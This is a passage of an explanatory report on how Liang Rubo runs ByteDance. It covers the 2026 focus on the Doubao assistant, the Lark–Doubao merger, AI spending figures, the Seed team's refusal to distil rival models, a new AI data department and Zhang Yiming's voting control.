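Liang also no longer decides what Americans may post on TikTok. In January 2026, under the settlement that kept the app available in the United States, a joint venture took over user data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm there. Outside investors own most of the venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. ByteDance also kept TikTok's American advertising and e-commerce, so Liang is still responsible for much of the money the app earns from Americans.

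In 2025 Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance to help lead AI research and development, reporting directly to Liang, according to two ByteDance employees who spoke to The Information. That put Wu on the same level as Chew. Wu had spent 17 years at Google, where he was a vice-president and one of the main researchers in charge of its Gemini models.

ByteDance researches and trains its AI models in a department called Seed. In *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, Deng Yongyi and Zhang Yuxin (2026) write that Seed has been a separate unit since it began and that its head answers directly to top management. This agrees with The Information's report about Wu, though "top management" could mean more people than Liang. Seed's staff have their own share scheme. In 2025 Seed also set up Seed Edge, a long-term research group with no OKRs or performance reviews. Its researchers are exempt from the kind of appraisal that Liang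 later made stricter for managers.

### Doubao as the goal for 2026

At an all-hands meeting on 29 January 2026, Liang made "scaling new heights" the company's motto for the year and said the short-term goal was its Doubao assistant, called Dola abroad. Doubao is also the name of ByteDance's family of AI models.

Liang explained the choice with a short history of computing, summarised in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI* (Sun, 2026). He argued that a major opportunity comes along every 15 to 20 years, and that so far these had been the personal computer, the web and the smartphone. Each was bigger than the one before, and companies that had succeeded with one often had a better chance at the next. But the time in which to succeed was getting shorter. Competition over personal computers lasted more than a decade, whereas Apple and Google's Android had clearly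 won the smartphone market by 2011, four years after the iPhone came out. He thought AI was at least as important as the earlier shifts, and that ByteDance therefore had to act now.

Three earlier cases are not much evidence for a pattern, and Liang's best examples were companies that had made the jump successfully. He was more sober about ByteDance's own position. He ranked its general models among the best in China and its image and video models among the international leaders, but said Doubao still trailed the world's top products, although it was growing quickly.

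He also wanted to sell AI to businesses through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud unit. Volcano Engine's fastest-growing line in 2025 was "model as a service", in which customers pay to use a model that Volcano Engine runs for them. Liang argued that ByteDance's models would become more capable all round only if the company did well with both consumers and businesses.

He promised leading pay in every major market to recruit and keep the necessary people. ByteDance had told staff in December 2025 that it would increase the bonus pool, including stock options, by 35% from the previous appraisal cycle.

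Liang repeated the message to customers on 23 June, in a video speech to a Volcano Engine conference. He said ByteDance had spent several years narrowing its range of businesses to concentrate on AI, and that within AI it was concentrating on better models. The technology site Kuai Keji quotes him as promising that investment in model services would be "long-term and firm". Wang Tianyi and Tao Feng (2026) report in *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰* that he also called the AI industry young and urged it to return to fundamentals and real uses.

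According to Caiwen's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：收缩业务宽度，全面聚焦AI* (2026), Liang said in the speech that companies had moved on from asking whether to use AI to asking how. Chaojujiao reported this as ByteDance itself no longer asking whether to work on AI. Caiwen's version is more likely to be accurate, since Liang was talking to business customers and ByteDance had been developing AI models for years.

### The July merger

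In July 2026, ByteDance broke up Lark and combined its product work with Doubao's. Liang gave his reasons at the next all-hands meeting, on 6 August. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, he said AI was improving office work faster than he had expected, which made business customers more important. More than nine in ten new Lark customers were also buying its AI products.

That figure only partly supports his case. It covers new customers, who may differ from the companies already using Lark, and those who buy an AI product may not use it much. Still, it suggests that ByteDance could now hardly sell office software without AI.

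Liang gave a more technical reason at a Lark event on 15 September. He said that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, were becoming practical and had to work closely with both the models and the software people use at work. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) reports that he promised more resources for business customers.

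The merger partly reversed Liang's own 2021 reorganisation, which had made Lark a separate unit. An agent that reads a company's messages, edits its documents and runs on Volcano Engine's computers involves all three businesses, so the case for keeping them apart had weakened. But the merger also made Lark depend on people with other priorities, and after two months it was too early to tell whether that would harm Lark.

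### How much ByteDance is spending

Published figures for ByteDance's AI spending differ widely. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that management was considering capital spending of $70 billion that year and $100 billion in 2027, according to Deng and Zhang. They add that the 2027 figure would be four times the 2025 level, which implies that ByteDance spent about $25 billion in 2025. Chaojujiao also cites the $70 billion figure, along with a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance had raised its planned 2026 AI capital spending to more than 200 billion yuan, or a little under $30 billion.

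Bloomberg reported an upper figure under discussion for all capital spending, such as data centres, servers and chips, while the South China Morning Post reported a plan for AI alone. The lower figure is the safer guide to what ByteDance had decided. Even that was about a third more than the roughly 150 billion yuan that Chaojujiao gives for AI in 2025.

Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, explained on 3 December why the department wants so much computing power. He said ByteDance had not invested in any other company that makes general AI models because it wanted to use its limited resources to train larger models itself. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leading foreign laboratories train on several times as much data as Chinese companies do, and that AI models generate at least half of the laboratories' data, which takes a lot of computing power.

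### Distillation and the August meeting

At the August meeting, Liang said that Doubao was still competitive and that Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, was among the best in the world. But he said the company's large language models, which produce text and underlie the assistant, had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, people familiar with the meeting told Caixin for *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). He told staff to accept being behind for a time and to keep developing models in-house.

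Distillation would have been a faster way to catch up. The developer using it sends many questions to another company's model, usually a stronger one, and trains its own model on the answers. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the new model can learn that too, which saves the developer much of the time and computing it would otherwise need. The dispute at ByteDance was about distilling other companies' models, since distilling a company's own large model into a smaller one is common and uncontroversial.

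At a meeting of the whole Seed team in July, Zhang had ruled out relying on distillation to improve its models. He said models required long-term thinking and delayed gratification, and that Seed should not use other people's outputs to gain a temporary place in the rankings, according to ByteDance insiders cited in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (Luo Yidan, 2026). He accepted that Seed might fall behind its competitors in the meantime.

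Liang gave the same justification on 6 August. National Business Daily quotes him as saying that ByteDance was developing its own models because it wanted the team to delay gratification and build a sound technical base, which was "key" to achieving AGI in the long run. He dismissed a report that the company was responding to outside pressure as a wild guess. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Liang therefore treats AGI as something ByteDance can work towards, but he does not say here when it might arrive or what it would be like.

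His position in August is hard to reconcile with his argument in January. If the time left to win is getting shorter, a company that lets its rivals pull ahead may miss its chance. Zhu offered an answer in December, when he said that distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but that a company that took such shortcuts would find it hard to approach the limits of what AI can do. On this view, distillation would have brought ByteDance closer to the leaders but never past them.

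Zhu also gave two technical reasons. First, he expects models to do more of their reasoning in internal calculations that people can't read, so the reasoning that others can collect will become less useful. Second, distilled data makes it hard for researchers to judge their own work. If they add trillions of words or word fragments from another model late in training, results improve quickly, but they can't tell how good the earlier stages were. The second reason is more persuasive because it would apply even if rivals' reasoning remained readable.

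Zhu admitted that the policy was a gamble. He said ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic and could suffer badly if it failed to keep up. Employees told The Information that the refusal to distil was one reason ByteDance's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories, according to a summary on the technology site DoNews.

It is less clear whether outside pressure played a part. American officials and AI companies had accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models, and ByteDance had TikTok to protect. But Hu Zhe, a commentator writing on the website Huxiu, points out that Seed's new rules also forbade distilling Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Hu argues that distilling those models would have carried no political risk.

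But Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had prompted the latest internal debate. On 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of having distilled it from an Anthropic model. Hu reports that outside researchers thought the charge made little technical sense. Even so, if ByteDance had trained on K3, its critics could have accused it of indirectly copying Anthropic's work. So the breadth of the ban doesn't rule out political caution as a motive, and Liang had an obvious interest in denying that motive. Zhu's technical reasons are strong enough to have mattered as well.

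### AI data and safety

In August 2026 ByteDance also formed a department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Seed and Douyin. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) names Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, as its head. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023.

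The department's reported duties are almost entirely about data. Staff find data for ByteDance's models, generate more of it with AI, clean it, set standards and check its quality. TechNode lists no specific safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. The department may deal with harmful content, but that is a guess based only on Wang's earlier job. TechNode doesn't say that Liang decided to create the department.

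In his reported remarks, Liang came closest to discussing AI risk at the January meeting, where he said ByteDance needed "world-class public trust" to provide more basic services. He said the company would therefore take the concerns of the public and regulators seriously and protect its users' interests, especially their data and privacy. The reported remarks don't show what he thinks about other dangers, such as people misusing powerful models or developers losing control of them.

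### Zhang's votes

Zhang can control ByteDance without owning most of its shares because he holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary ones. For example, if one person holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the other 80 carry one vote each, that person needs just over four votes per share for a majority. With ten votes per share, they would have 200 of 280 votes, or about 71%. ByteDance has not published how many votes Zhang's shares carry, but The Information's chart describes them as giving him control of the company, and Fortune's *Zhang Yiming* (2025) cites Reuters as saying that he still had most of the votes.

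The Information and Fortune both named Liang as chairman in 2025, though reports have differed on Zhang's place in the company since he gave up the chair in 2021. The Information listed four other directors: Arthur Dantchik of Susquehanna, William Ford of the investment firm General Atlantic, Neil Shen of Sequoia's Chinese business, and Xavier Niel, the founder of the French telecoms company Iliad. Liang was the only ByteDance executive among the five. A chairman leads the board's discussions but normally can't outvote a controlling shareholder, so the title protects Liang less from Zhang than it may seem to.

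The best evidence that Liang runs the company is the range of decisions he has announced and defended. He set the goal for 2026, explained the merger to staff and then to customers, and has the heads of TikTok and AI research reporting to him. Zhang may have played a larger part than the reports show, since the two men can talk privately. But Liang has repeatedly restructured the company, and it would be strange if Zhang, who resigned to escape daily management, were making those decisions for him.

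The case that Zhang sets its direction depends largely on the July meeting. Hu writes that Zhang personally made the decision on distillation, and that since stepping down he has studied AI intensively and sat in on Seed's main technical reviews. If so, he has done what he said he would do in 2021, when he complained that he could no longer keep up with machine learning. Hu also describes two earlier proposals within Seed to use foreign models' outputs, one in January 2025 and one late that year. Neither won support at the top, and Hu infers that Zhang was behind at least the first refusal. But the account of these debates comes from a single outlet, which did not name the person who refused.

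The original reports of the July meeting are also less clear about who decided. According to DoNews, Zhang rarely spoke at Seed's meetings and spoke at this one only after other managers had explained why the company would not distil. He seems to have been backing an existing policy. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) adds that the report it relied on did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Liang was already chief executive in April 2023, when, according to Hu, ByteDance adopted an internal rule against training on data from OpenAI's GPT models.

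The early rule did not work perfectly. That December, The Verge reported that ByteDance had secretly used OpenAI's technology to develop its own model, and OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT's output to annotate data early in the project and had removed it from the training data by about the middle of the year. Yicai reports that in 2026 Seed began to look for unusual use of outside models by its own staff and to filter those models' output from its training data more strictly.

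Zhang's speech probably ended an argument among Seed's researchers that Liang and their managers had been unable to end. Liang used the phrase "delay gratification" soon afterward, which shows that he was willing to defend the policy in Zhang's terms, but he may have held the same view all along. Zhang also has a lot of money at stake. In October 2026 he again became the richest person in China, which CBS News' *TikTok parent ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming reclaims spot as China's richest person* (2026) attributes to ByteDance's push into AI.
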